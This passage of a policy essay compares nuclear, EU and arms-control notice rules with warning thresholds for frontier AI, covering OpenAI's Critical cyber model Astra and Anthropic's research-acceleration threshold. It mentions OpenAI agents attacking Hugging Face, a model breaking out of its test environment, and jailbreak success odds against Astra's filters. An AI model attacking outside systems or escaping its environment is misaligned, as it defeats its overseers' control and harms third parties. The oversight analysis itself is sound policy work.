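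The NRC then looks up its response in a table called the action matrix. The NRC's manual names its five columns, from "Licensee Response", where an all-green reactor gets only routine inspections, to "Unacceptable Performance". One white result is enough to move a reactor to column 2, a yellow one to column 3, and a red one to column 4. The NRC places each reactor separately, even when two share a site. In its *Reactor Oversight Process* listing, one white indicator from the second quarter of 2016 put the Salem 2 reactor in New Jersey in column 2, while Salem 1, on the same site, stayed in column 1.

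The NRC office involved also changes as performance falls. According to Beyond Nuclear's *Reactor Performance* (2024), a table compiled by an anti-nuclear group, the regional office handles columns 2 and 3, and headquarters becomes involved at columns 4 and 5. The possible responses range from management meetings to an order to shut the plant down, according to the NRC's *2Q/2000 ROP Action Matrix Summary*. A regional office can send the operator a new assessment as soon as it has settled on a finding worse than green, without waiting for the end of the quarter.

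The system the NRC replaced in 2000 shows what the matrix added. Inspectors rated each reactor about once every two years, and a poor rating could put it on a "Watch List". According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reactor Oversight Process*, the ratings led to little beyond observation, and the Dresden plant in Illinois was on the list for nearly eight of the process's last ten years. The group, which often criticizes the NRC, considers the white level a useful warning that comes before the risk has grown much.

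People still dispute the colours. *Confusing Report Card*, by TMIA, a Pennsylvania group that monitors nuclear plants, questioned two ratings at Peach Bottom. The NRC had given a green rating to a faulty valve on a cooling-water pump and a white rating, at least provisionally, to an electrical fault that triggered an automatic reactor shutdown. The colour is meant to show how few steps remained before core damage, but outsiders find it hard to check how the NRC counted them.

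Damage that nobody has found is a harder problem. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a large cavity in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. The NRC later rated the failure red, but the plant's indicators had been green and gave no warning because none of them measured corrosion of the lid.

The NRC uses a separate ladder for emergencies, when a quarterly review would be far too slow:

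- An unusual event is a possible decline in the plant's safety, with no expected release of radioactive material that would need a response off the site.
- An alert is an actual or possible substantial decline in safety, and the operator brings in its emergency staff.
- A site area emergency means that major safety functions have failed or probably will.
- A general emergency means that core damage is happening or imminent and the containment may fail, so the operator recommends that people nearby shelter or leave.

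Operators must be able to classify an emergency within 15 minutes of the first indications and tell state and local authorities within another 15. They must tell the NRC within an hour of the declaration.

An AI regulator could copy the table of fixed responses and the division between slow decline and emergencies. Rising test scores leave weeks for a decision, but a model breaking out of its test environment does not. The regulator could not copy the risk bands, because nobody can yet calculate the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe to within a factor of ten.

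### OpenAI's cyber thresholds in 2026

OpenAI has two cyber thresholds, High and Critical. Before it treated any model as High, OpenAI said in a post on cyber resilience that it was planning as though each new model could reach that level. It released the first model it treated as High in February 2026.

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that an unreleased model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company had reached this conclusion only the night before. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, such as isolated test environments and limited access to networks and tools. It also extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent and said it would ask government agencies and outside safety organisations to test the model.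 OpenAI was right to treat doubt as enough to trigger these duties, since waiting for proof would have left the model running under the old controls.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) named Astra the company's first Critical model, about seven months after its first High model. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack from a general goal. In expert-led tests, Astra had built a series of exploits that took control of a computer when the computer's browser opened a file.

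OpenAI planned to release Astra widely but to limit its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers, followed by a programme for people who defend computer systems. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test that tried to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for its predecessor. With a 91.5% refusal rate, an attacker who could make ten independent attempts would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, but the figure shows why the company added monitoring that can stop an activity after the model has agreed to it. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) noted OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

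The weak part of this record is the timing. OpenAI's policy requires safeguards during development for a Critical model, but the controls were not ready when the model was. On 18 August, a significant number of Astra projects were still on hold while engineers moved them to secure environments. High had been in force since February, but reaching it did not oblige the company to finish the protections for the next level. A warning threshold between High and Critical could have created that obligation.

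The ladder was also only part of the reason for the pauses. OpenAI stopped some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks, citing both the evidence about Astra and a July incident in which its agents attacked the company Hugging Face. It held back its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on 28 August, once it judged that it had met its new requirements, which it had written itself.

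OpenAI has since added safety reviews to its process. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, divides a model's life into research, internal use and release, and requires a review before the model advances. The move to a less protected setting triggers the review regardless of test scores, so it happens even if the tests have missed something. OpenAI also held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

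### Anthropic's pause pledge and its research threshold

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if the company's safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

The company's reason was that if one careful developer stopped alone, others with weaker protections would carry on and set the pace. OpenAI made a related argument in November in *People must remain in control of the future*. It said it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards.

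The argument has some merit, because a lone pause does little about a danger that several companies are approaching at once. But Anthropic's condition removes the pledge when the race is closest, which is also when a company is most tempted to cut corners. A pause can also prevent an accident with the company's own model, or the theft of its weights, even if competitors carry on.

In place of the pledge, Anthropic publishes goals with target dates. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal, set in February 2026, of finding ways round the company's biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the outside participants in its reward programme combined. The target date was 1 January 2027, and the company reported reaching the goal on 6 October. The goal has a deadline and a fairly clear test of success, but it isn't tied to what the models can do, so the target date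 would have been the same if they had improved twice as fast.

The policy had its hardest test this autumn, over the threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated version of that threshold among the policy's changes. In its first amended stock market filing, the company said it might soon meet the threshold. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that the company also admitted there that it had not always spotted a significant acceleration promptly and might fail to do so again.

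On 10 November Anthropic declared the threshold met. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the second amended filing, which says the decision was "based on what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress, not on current models. A day earlier, the company had said it did not think its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible, and declaring early is to Anthropic's credit, since a company that wanted to avoid the label could have waited for a model that clearly met the threshold.

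Three weeks later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed the start of pretraining, the long initial stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the aim was to improve weight security and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. The company also moved more than 100 technical staff to safety work. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new model to help improve later ones.

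These are real costs, but it is hard to say that the threshold caused them. Amodei said the delay was not a response to any particular incident but a way of holding the company to a higher standard. If AI abilities double every four months, six weeks is only about a third of the doubling time, and work on existing models continues meanwhile. The 14-day wait is about long enough for one ordinary round of tests. It would be a stronger safeguard if the model also had to pass them.

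Critics think the companies cannot be trusted with such decisions. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest* reports that he called for a complete ban on AI systems that develop their own successors. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, worried that a public listing would increase the pressure to stay ahead.

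On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to make systems safe. In an interview reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026), he compared the company to a driver who used to go 60 miles an hour, could now go 200 and chooses 90, which is still 50% faster than before. The critics have the better case on accountability, because nobody outside the company can make it stay at 90.

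### A sample ladder

The ladder of warning levels below is an illustration for cyberattacks, not a proposal from any government or company. The levels are based on the time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time, as in the margin calculation. The red line is again 40 hours, and the time horizon is assumed to double every four months.

| Level | Trigger | Duties and deadlines | Who must be told | Exit condition |
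|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 hours | Test monthly; within 30 days, submit a security plan and order harder tests | Regulator, within 7 days | A better test puts the model below 4 hours |
| 2 | 10 hours | Admit outside evaluators within 14 days; finish new security and misuse filters within 60 days; until then, offer hacking functions only to vetted users | Regulator and evaluators, within 3 days | Evaluators fail to get past the filters in a two-week trial |
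| 3 | 20 hours | Pause training that could raise hacking ability; release nothing new | Regulator and responsible minister, within 24 hours | Regulator approves a safety case; it must answer within 60 days |
| Red line | 40 hours | Prohibited | Regulator, immediately | None |

Each level's threshold is twice the one below it, so a developer has about four months to finish the work at one level before its model reaches the next. The exit threshold at level 1 is lower than the trigger so that small test errors do not move a model on and off the list. Level 1 includes harder tests because METR's current tasks become unreliable above 16 hours, and evaluators will need better ones before a model reaches level 3. If a test cannot show which level a model belongs to, the higher level applies.

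Suppose a model measures 4.5 hours on 1 January, which is below level 1, and the developer tests it every three months. On 1 April it measures 7.6 hours. The result takes a month to arrive, so the regulator hears in early May, when the model is at 9 hours. The developer then starts testing monthly, with results after two weeks. The test on 1 June gives 10.7 hours, which is level 2. Outside evaluators start by the end of June, and engineers finish the new security in mid-August.

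On 1 September the model's hacking ability measures 18 hours, and on 1 October 21.4. The developer learns this in the middle of October and pauses training, when the model is at about 23 hours. At the same pace it would have crossed the red line in the middle of January. The developer submits a safety case, and the regulator approves it before Christmas. The developer may then release the model and resume training on other abilities, but must still keep the model's hacking ability below 40 hours.

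The pause could not safely start much later. With a measurement error of half a doubling, a model measured at 23 hours has about a 6% chance of already being over the red line. But because a pause stops most of the growth, the regulator can take two months to review the safety case without the margin shrinking much. New tools can still make a paused model more capable, so the monthly tests should continue.

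If the measure doubled every 89 days instead, the same ladder would work badly. The model would already be at 11.6 hours, beyond level 2, when the regulator first heard about level 1. The pause would come in mid-August, with the model at 26.5 hours and about a 12% chance that it was over the line. The new security would not be ready until that week. The regulator would have to lower the triggers, require faster tests or demand the security work at level 1.

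### Duties so heavy that developers avoid finding the crossing

A developer controls much of the evidence that would put its own model on a higher level. It can test less often, use weaker tools to draw out the model's abilities or argue about an ambiguous result until the next version is ready. The temptation grows with the cost of the duty. A developer that thinks only about money will hide a crossing when

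cost of the duty > chance of being caught × penalty

If a pause costs a developer $1 billion and the chance of being caught evading it is 20%, the penalty must exceed $5 billion for honesty to be the less expensive choice. If outside evaluators raise the chance to 80%, the penalty need only exceed $1.25 billion. If the duty is only a report that costs $1 million, a penalty just over $5 million is enough, even with a 20% chance of being caught. This is a good reason to keep duties at the lowest warning levels inexpensive, and to bring in outside evaluators before the level that requires a pause.

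Neither company's record in 2026 proves avoidance. OpenAI announced its own doubts about Astra and accepted expensive delays. Anthropic might have been slow to notice faster progress because it was difficult to measure. But both cases depended on a company volunteering bad news about itself, and a regulator should not count on that every time.

OpenAI plans as though each new model will reach High, which removes part of the temptation to soften tests. If the safeguards apply unless tests show that the model is safely below the threshold, a developer gains nothing by testing badly. Fixing test dates and counting an unclear result as a crossing also reduce the temptation. Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues also recommended protected channels for reporting breaches of a company's own rules. These would help because employees are likely to notice a softened test before anyone else.

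A shared standard would make it easier for developers to be honest, since a developer that pauses loses less if its competitors must pause at the same point. OpenAI has proposed thresholds based largely on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, together with other tests. Going past the first threshold would depend on how well people can monitor the model. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the proposal leaves enforcement unresolved. It adds that OpenAI's published values come from internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them, and that Pachocki admits the values are hard to compare between laboratories. Developers would still be tempted to be dishonest if each measured itself against the standard.

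### Duties so light that crossing changes nothing

Dresden's years on the Watch List are the clearest example of a warning that obliged nobody to do much. A company's warning levels can fail in the same way if its policy promises only to "assess" or "consider" once a model reaches one. The levels may still inform the public, but people stop paying attention after a few crossings without visible consequences.

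The simplest remedy is to write down the consequence before anyone reaches the level and make it automatic, as the action matrix does. The duty should also be something the developer isn't already doing. If every leading company already tests monthly, a level that requires monthly tests adds nothing, and the regulator should move that duty down a level and replace it with a stronger one.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so a company that doesn't take the steps it promised at a warning level risks legal penalties. This may encourage companies to promise less, since a vague framework is easier to comply with. A regulator could stop developers from competing to have the weakest framework by setting minimum duties for each level.

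Automatic duties will sometimes be wrong for a particular case. The NRC's manual has a procedure for deviating from the action matrix in such cases. An AI regulator could do the same if a named senior official had to approve each exception and publish the reasons, so that making an exception takes more effort than following the rule.

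## Requiring notice before a model reaches a threshold

The first step of the sample ladder is weak because the invented model was already at 9 hours when the regulator heard that it had passed 5. A regulator who learns of a crossing only afterwards has lost part of the margin. The alternative is to require developers to give an authority advance notice that a model is going to reach a threshold.

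Advance notice is easiest to require when the threshold measures something that people plan, such as compute, because the notice can then have a firm due date. Notice based on capability depends on a forecast.

### The nuclear rule on new plants

The IAEA once set its deadline for notice of new nuclear plants too late. States with safeguards agreements must send the agency the design of each plant so that inspectors can plan how to check it. Code 3.1, a paragraph in a technical annex to the agreement, sets the deadline. The 1976 version required the design no later than 180 days before the plant first received nuclear material, so a state could spend years building an enrichment plant without telling the agency.

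After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had been secretly building large uranium enrichment plants at Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat. Iraq had also processed uranium that it never declared, so an earlier deadline for reporting plants would not have stopped the concealment. But under the old rule, an unfinished plant was not in itself evidence of a breach. In February 1992 the IAEA's board adopted a stricter rule, modified Code 3.1. A state must now send preliminary design information as soon as it decides to build a plant or authorises construction, and add details as the design develops.

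The new rule gives inspectors years to prepare instead of months. A state caught building a secret plant can also no longer say that it planned to declare the plant later.

Iran had used that defence in 2002, when an exiled opposition group revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz and Iran said it had not yet been obliged to declare it. Iran accepted the modified code in February 2003. In March 2007, days after the UN Security Council tightened sanctions, it announced that it was suspending the modified code and returning to the old one, arguing that its parliament had never ratified the change. The IAEA replied that a state cannot alter these arrangements on its own.

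The dispute became urgent in September 2009, when Iran told the agency about a second enrichment plant, at Fordow, a few days before the United States, Britain and France revealed it publicly. Iran said it had decided to build the plant in 2007, after suspending the modified code, and that it was reporting well before the 180-day deadline. Even by Iran's own account, the report was about two years late under the modified code. The agency found that Iran had acted inconsistently with its obligations.

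The legal position was less clear than that finding suggests. Earlier in 2009 the IAEA's legal adviser had told the board that Iran was not following the annex, but that it was difficult to call this in itself a breach of the main safeguards agreement. Iran applied the modified code again under the 2015 nuclear agreement and stopped in 2021.

An AI law could avoid part of this by putting the notice duty in its main text, with its own penalty. It should also tie the "decision" to something that leaves a record, such as a budget approval or a contract for chips. Otherwise a developer could say, as Iran did, that it had decided later than outsiders thought.

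### The EU rule on training compute

The EU AI Act has the closest equivalent for AI. Article 51 classifies a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because a model cannot be tested before it exists, the Act uses a training-compute threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations as a proxy for capability. Developers may cross the threshold, but they must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

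Article 52 requires the developer to notify the European Commission "without delay and in any event within two weeks" after the model meets the condition or "it becomes known that it will be met". The second trigger requires advance notice. Both triggers remain in the text on the Commission's *Article 52* page, which includes the amendments of July 2026.

A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, gives the reason. Training takes considerable planning, and developers allocate compute before they start, so they can know in advance that a model will cross the threshold. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out what follows from this in practice:

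- Before the large pretraining run starts, the developer estimates the total compute that it will use.
- If the estimate is over the threshold, the developer notifies the Commission within two weeks. The notice gives the estimate to two significant figures and explains the method.
- If the estimate is under the threshold, the developer keeps track of its compute throughout the model's life, and gives notice if it learns that the total will cross.

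Developers must count the compute they use for pretraining, fine-tuning and generating private synthetic training data, including samples they discard. They may leave out testing, failed experiments and the training of a larger "parent" model that they then distil by training a smaller model to imitate it. The estimate of the total must be accurate to within 30%.

A developer can argue in its notice that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. It has to meet the duties while the Commission considers the argument, and the Commission does not accept planned safeguards as a reason for an exception. If a developer fails to notify, the Commission can classify the model as posing systemic risk without a notice and fine the developer. The developer may begin training without waiting for a reply to its notice.

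### Dating the notice for an invented run

The guidelines give a formula for estimating compute from hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds of training

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the run achieves. Suppose a company plans to train on 20,000 chips for 60 days, each chip can perform at a peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and utilisation is 40%. Together the chips perform 8 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, or about 6.9 × 10²³ a day. The whole run uses 4.1 × 10²⁵ operations, about four times the threshold, and crosses it after 14.5 days.

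The company approves the plan and reserves the chips on 11 January 2027, then starts training on 1 March. The table also includes two deadlines from the EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025). A company that signs the code must confirm its safety framework within four weeks of the notice and give the AI Office a copy within five business days of confirming it.

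| Date in 2027 | What happens |
|---|---|
| 11 January | The company knows that the run will cross the threshold |
| 25 January | Last day to notify the Commission |
| 22 February | Last day to confirm the safety framework, if the notice went in on 25 January |
| 1 March | Training begins, and the AI Office must have the framework |
| 15 March | The run passes 10²⁵ operations |
| 29 March | Last day to notify if the duty began only at the crossing |
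| 29 April | Training ends |

Advance notice reaches the Commission seven weeks before the model crosses the threshold, and nine weeks before notice given after the crossing could arrive. By 29 March, the training run would already have used almost twice the threshold amount of compute.

Those seven weeks depend on the notice period starting when the company approves the plan. The guidelines say only that the company should make its estimate before the run starts. A company that finished its calculation on 28 February could claim it had until 14 March, one day before the crossing. With 100,000 chips, the same run would pass the threshold on 3 March, and the notice could arrive 11 days after that. The words "without delay" and the recital on planning count against such a claim, but a fixed minimum notice period would settle the question. The Commission could ask for notice when the company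 reserves the chips, and in any case at least 30 days before training.

The duty to keep track matters because a company can change its plans during training. Suppose a smaller run uses 5,000 of the same chips and is planned for 45 days. The estimate is 7.8 × 10²⁴, so the company does not have to give notice. If it decides on day 40 to train for 60 days instead, the total becomes just over 10²⁵. Notice is due by day 54, and the run crosses the threshold on day 58. Extra fine-tuning after the run could also push the total past the threshold.

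### What the AI Office can do with a notice

The duty to notify has applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 its AI Office has been able to demand information, test models and require a company to reduce risks or withdraw a model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, while a notice takes a few days of staff time. Few companies would have reason to hide a training run if they thought they might be caught.

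The European Commission's page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical dialogues with developers as the office's first choice, with formal powers for cases where talks are not enough. The office sent its first formal requests for information within weeks. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of requests asked about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. By Mondaq's account, neither set concerned late notice, so the two-week deadline has not yet been tested publicly.

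A notice is useful only if somebody acts on it. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began. That may be enough to follow the few companies that train the largest models, but not to test every model above 10²⁵ operations before its release.

Notice of a training run also doesn't cover what the model does later. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU learned from a company blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face (高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

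### Forecasts of capability

For capability, the closest thing to advance notice is the Code of Practice's requirement that companies forecast when they will reach a higher risk tier. Companies must do their best to collect evidence for this forecast from how people use their current models. METR (2025) published a sample safety framework based on the Code, with a separate section for these forecasts.

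The Code also requires a company, before it releases a model, to describe to the AI Office how it intends to develop the model further over the next six months, and how later models may differ in their abilities and behaviour. When the company reviews its framework, it must consider how it expects to build and use its models over the next 12 months.

These forecasts will be much less precise than a compute estimate. In the invented run, a 30% error in the rate of computing could put the crossing anywhere from 12 to 21 March. Suppose instead that the next risk tier begins at a time horizon of 10 hours and a company's best model measures 5. If the time horizon doubles every four months, the company should expect to reach the tier in four months. If it doubles every 89 days, the wait is about three months, and if it doubles every seven months, the wait is seven months. With a four-month doubling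 time, a measurement error of half a doubling moves the expected date by about two months in either direction.

A regulator can still attach a duty to such a forecast. For instance, a developer might have to give notice once it thinks a model is more likely than not to reach the next tier within six months. With a four-month doubling time, six months is 1.5 doublings, so the duty would begin when the model was measured at about 3.5 hours. The Code requires the forecast, but it doesn't require the company to contact the office when the forecast date is close.

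A notice requirement might have helped with GPT-6 Astra, which was ready before the stricter controls it needed. If OpenAI had been required to warn a regulator six months ahead, it would have had to estimate when it would reach Critical soon after reaching High, and explain which controls it would finish by then.

### Notice and registration in the United States

The United States nearly had a notice rule for training runs. According to *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), the 2023 executive order required developers to tell the federal government about training activities, who held the model weights and what safety tests had found. The requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for those trained mainly on genetic sequences. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to implement it,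 with quarterly reports covering runs planned for the next six months. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the rule took effect.

The state laws that followed require developers to report at a later stage. California's SB 53 also uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and it covers developers once they start training a model they intend to take past that level. But they don't have to publish a report on the model until they release it. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. A summary could reveal a dangerous model before its release, but the law sets no reporting deadline before training.

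New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and adds a registration requirement. A large developer must file a statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The state will then know which companies to watch, but not when any of them will train its next model. Both states also require developers to report serious incidents, but these reports come after the event.

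US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed in September 2025 that developers take part in a federal testing programme before deploying an advanced model. That would give the government a chance to stop a release, but the model would already exist, and someone could already have stolen it.

The hypothetical run of 4.1 × 10²⁵ operations would require a notice in Europe but fall below the threshold in both states. It would have to continue for about 145 days to reach 10²⁶ operations.

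### Wrong forecasts

Developers cancel runs, extend them and change their methods, so some notices will be wrong. An unnecessary notice does very little harm if it triggers only a conversation or an extra test. The Code already treats companies' statements about their future plans as subject to change. A regulator should punish a company for hiding a plan or failing to correct a notice, but not for an honest mistake. If it fined companies for every wrong forecast, they would make their forecasts vague to avoid the fines.

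Companies already publish uncertain forecasts when the law requires it, as Anthropic did about its research threshold in its stock market filing. Regulators could also compare each company's past forecasts with what happened. If a company has twice forecast that it would reach a threshold in a year and then reached it in five months, the regulator has grounds to begin the next set of duties earlier.

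### Business secrets

Competitors can use the size and date of a training run to estimate when a new product will arrive and how ambitious it will be. Kolt and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google DeepMind, proposed that developers report current and upcoming runs only to governments. Independent experts and other developers would receive information about risks and safeguards, but developers would receive it only if they also contributed. The group admitted that the two kinds of information overlap. For example, a new method of making a model follow instructions is a safety measure that also improves the product.

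The EU's notice requires developers to disclose less than that proposal would. The developer gives one number and the method used to calculate it, although the method also reveals some information. The hardware formula uses the number of chips and the length of the training run, and the alternative formula multiplies the size of the model by the amount of training text. The Act protects trade secrets, but it also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk. The Commission could avoid announcing a product early by adding each model to the list only when the company releases it.

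Governments can leak the reports they receive or have them stolen. Kolt and colleagues wanted the bodies that receive reports to be able to protect them, and to be technically competent and independent. Keeping the notice brief limits the damage if that protection fails, so a regulator should ask for detailed designs only when it has a reason to.

### Models that need less compute

Compute is a crude measure of risk. In a survey by Schuett and colleagues, some experts thought that developers could game compute thresholds, and most agreed that compute should not be the only basis for deciding whether a risk is unacceptable. But a duty to notify can rely on a much cruder measure than a ban can.

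Distillation is the clearest gap in the EU rule. A company could train a parent model with 4 × 10²⁵ operations, keep it for research, and sell a smaller model that learned from it using only 5 × 10²⁴. The smaller model may have many of the parent's abilities, but its compute total leaves out the parent's training. The Act may not cover the parent either, because it applies to models that companies place on the market. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that placing a model on the market includes internal use that is essential to a product or service, which leaves the status of a pure research model in doubt. A model that speeds up its developer's research could therefore become dangerous before anyone had to give notice. The Commission could narrow the gap by counting the parent's compute, and legislators could extend the duty to models that companies use only internally.

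Another gap is changes that other companies make to a model. A company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on the developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the invented model, that is about 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations, and removing a model's safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that.

The Commission can classify a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. This power means efficient models can still be regulated, but it doesn't provide advance notice, because somebody has to notice the model first. A second trigger would work better for these models. Developers already test unfinished versions during training, so the law could require notice when one comes within a set distance of a capability threshold, however much compute it has used.

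## Advance notice of military activities between rivals

No regulator can fine the United States or China for hiding a training run, as one can fine a developer, so rival states can only agree to warn each other. They have done so since the early 1970s for missile tests, naval operations and army exercises, which are lawful but can look like the start of an attack.

In January 1995, Russian officers mistook a Norwegian research rocket for an American submarine-launched missile. *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026), a history of launch notices for the research institute Pacific Forum, counts this among the incidents that made Russia and the United States want more openness about missiles. Norway had announced the launch, but the message never reached the radar crew. Advance notice bans nothing and takes little effort, but it helps only if it reaches the people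 watching for an attack before they have to judge what they are seeing.

### What the main agreements require

The United States and the Soviet Union began with partial rules. Their 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents requires each to announce any missile launch that will leave its own territory in the other's direction, but does not specify how many hours ahead. The 1972 agreement on incidents at sea came after the two navies had harassed each other's ships for years and a Soviet bomber had crashed in 1968 while flying low over an American aircraft carrier. It forbids certain manoeuvres and requires each side to warn ships and aircraft before any dangerous activity. These warnings close an area for a time, and the side issuing them need not give a reason.

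Neither agreement required notice of a Soviet missile fired from one end of the country to the other. The 1988 agreement on launch notices extended the requirement to every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile.

| Agreement | Trigger | Deadline | Content of the notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet, nuclear accidents, 1971 | Missile launch beyond national territory towards the other side | In advance, with no set period | Not specified |
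| US–Soviet, incidents at sea, 1972 | Activity on the high seas that endangers ships or aircraft | 3 to 5 days | Area and time to avoid |
| US–Soviet, missile launches, 1988 | Any launch of a long-range ballistic missile | 24 hours | Date, launch area and impact area |
| India–Pakistan, exercises, 1991 | Major military exercises | Weeks to months, longer for larger exercises | Schedule of the exercise |
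| India–Pakistan, missile tests, 2005 | Flight test of a surface-to-surface ballistic missile | 72 hours before a five-day launch window | The planned test, with separate warnings to ships and aircraft |
| Vienna Document, 2011 | 9,000 troops, 250 tanks, 500 armoured combat vehicles or 250 heavy guns | 42 days | Purpose, dates, area and forces |

The 1988 text, which the U.S. State Department has published, lets the sender keep some details secret. For a submarine launch, the sender names only the sea or the quarter of the ocean and may draw the impact area as large as it likes. A notice is valid for four days, so a launch announced for 3 March can take place as late as 6 March without another notice.

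The two countries made two more agreements in 1989. One requires 14 days' notice of one major exercise with heavy bombers each year. The other, on dangerous military activities, covers troops who stray over a border, lasers that could injure people, and interference with the other side's command networks.

The Vienna Document is a set of politically binding commitments, not a treaty, among the 57 members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), including the United States, Russia and Ukraine. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Vienna Document* (2023), a state must invite observers once an exercise reaches 13,000 troops or 300 tanks.

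The document has a separate procedure for unannounced movements. If a state's forces carry out unusual and militarily significant activity away from their normal bases, any other member may ask for an explanation. According to the European Leadership Network's *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro Atlantic Area Annex* (2016), the request has to give the cause of concern and, where possible, the type and place of the activity. The answer is due within 48 hours. The asking state can then have a meeting within another 48 hours, and either side can call in all the members within 48 hours of that, so a complaint can reach all 57 states in about six days.

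### How well missile notices have worked

The 1988 agreement has the best record. Alberque and colleagues found no reported disruption since it took effect. Russia stopped carrying out New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, in February 2023, but said it was still sending launch notices. In November 2024 it warned Washington before attacking Ukraine with its new Oreshnik missile, and told the Americans that the missile was not heading for them.

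New START expired on 5 February 2026, ending its limits on warheads and launchers. Its inspections and regular data exchanges had already stopped. The separate agreements on advance notice of missile launches and bomber exercises remain in force. Compliance records are mostly confidential, so Alberque and colleagues inferred from the lack of accusations that both sides still send notices. This is fairly weak evidence, though each side would have reason to complain if the other stopped.

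The launch agreement has survived partly because its negotiators separated it from START, a much larger arms treaty for which they had drafted similar rules. In mid-May 1988 the United States proposed signing the launch notices as a separate agreement, according to a White House statement held by the Reagan Library (1988), and the two foreign ministers signed it on 31 May. START took another three years to negotiate, and its requirement to share full missile test data ended when the treaty expired in 2009.

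In 2000 the two governments agreed on a more ambitious plan to open a centre in Moscow where 16 Americans and 19 Russians would work together around the clock, sharing data from their early-warning systems. A companion agreement would have required notices before and after launches, including those of space rockets. The plans stalled over funding, liability, tax and American missile defence, and the centre never opened.

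Notice arrangements among many states have also worked less well. The Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary 2002 arrangement, asks its roughly 150 members to announce launches of ballistic missiles and space rockets. Russia stopped doing so in 2008, complaining that the United States and others were not announcing theirs. Two years later the United States agreed to provide notices, according to The Moscow Times' *US agrees to announce missile launches*. China, Pakistan, North Korea and Iran have never joined.

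India and Pakistan have kept up their 2005 agreement, although each complains that the other has failed to announce some tests. The agreement does not cover cruise missiles. On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile, which flew more than 100 km into Pakistan before crashing. No rule on advance notice could have covered an accident, but the two governments had hotlines for this kind of message and did not use them. India acknowledged the launch 48 hours later at a press conference.

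### Exercises kept under the limit

The Vienna Document is easier to evade because it counts troops. Its limits apply to forces taking part in one exercise under one command. A state that wants to move 26,100 soldiers can split them into three supposedly unrelated exercises of 8,700 each and avoid having to give notice. It can also call a surprise exercise, since the 42-day notice rule does not apply when the troops themselves have had no warning.

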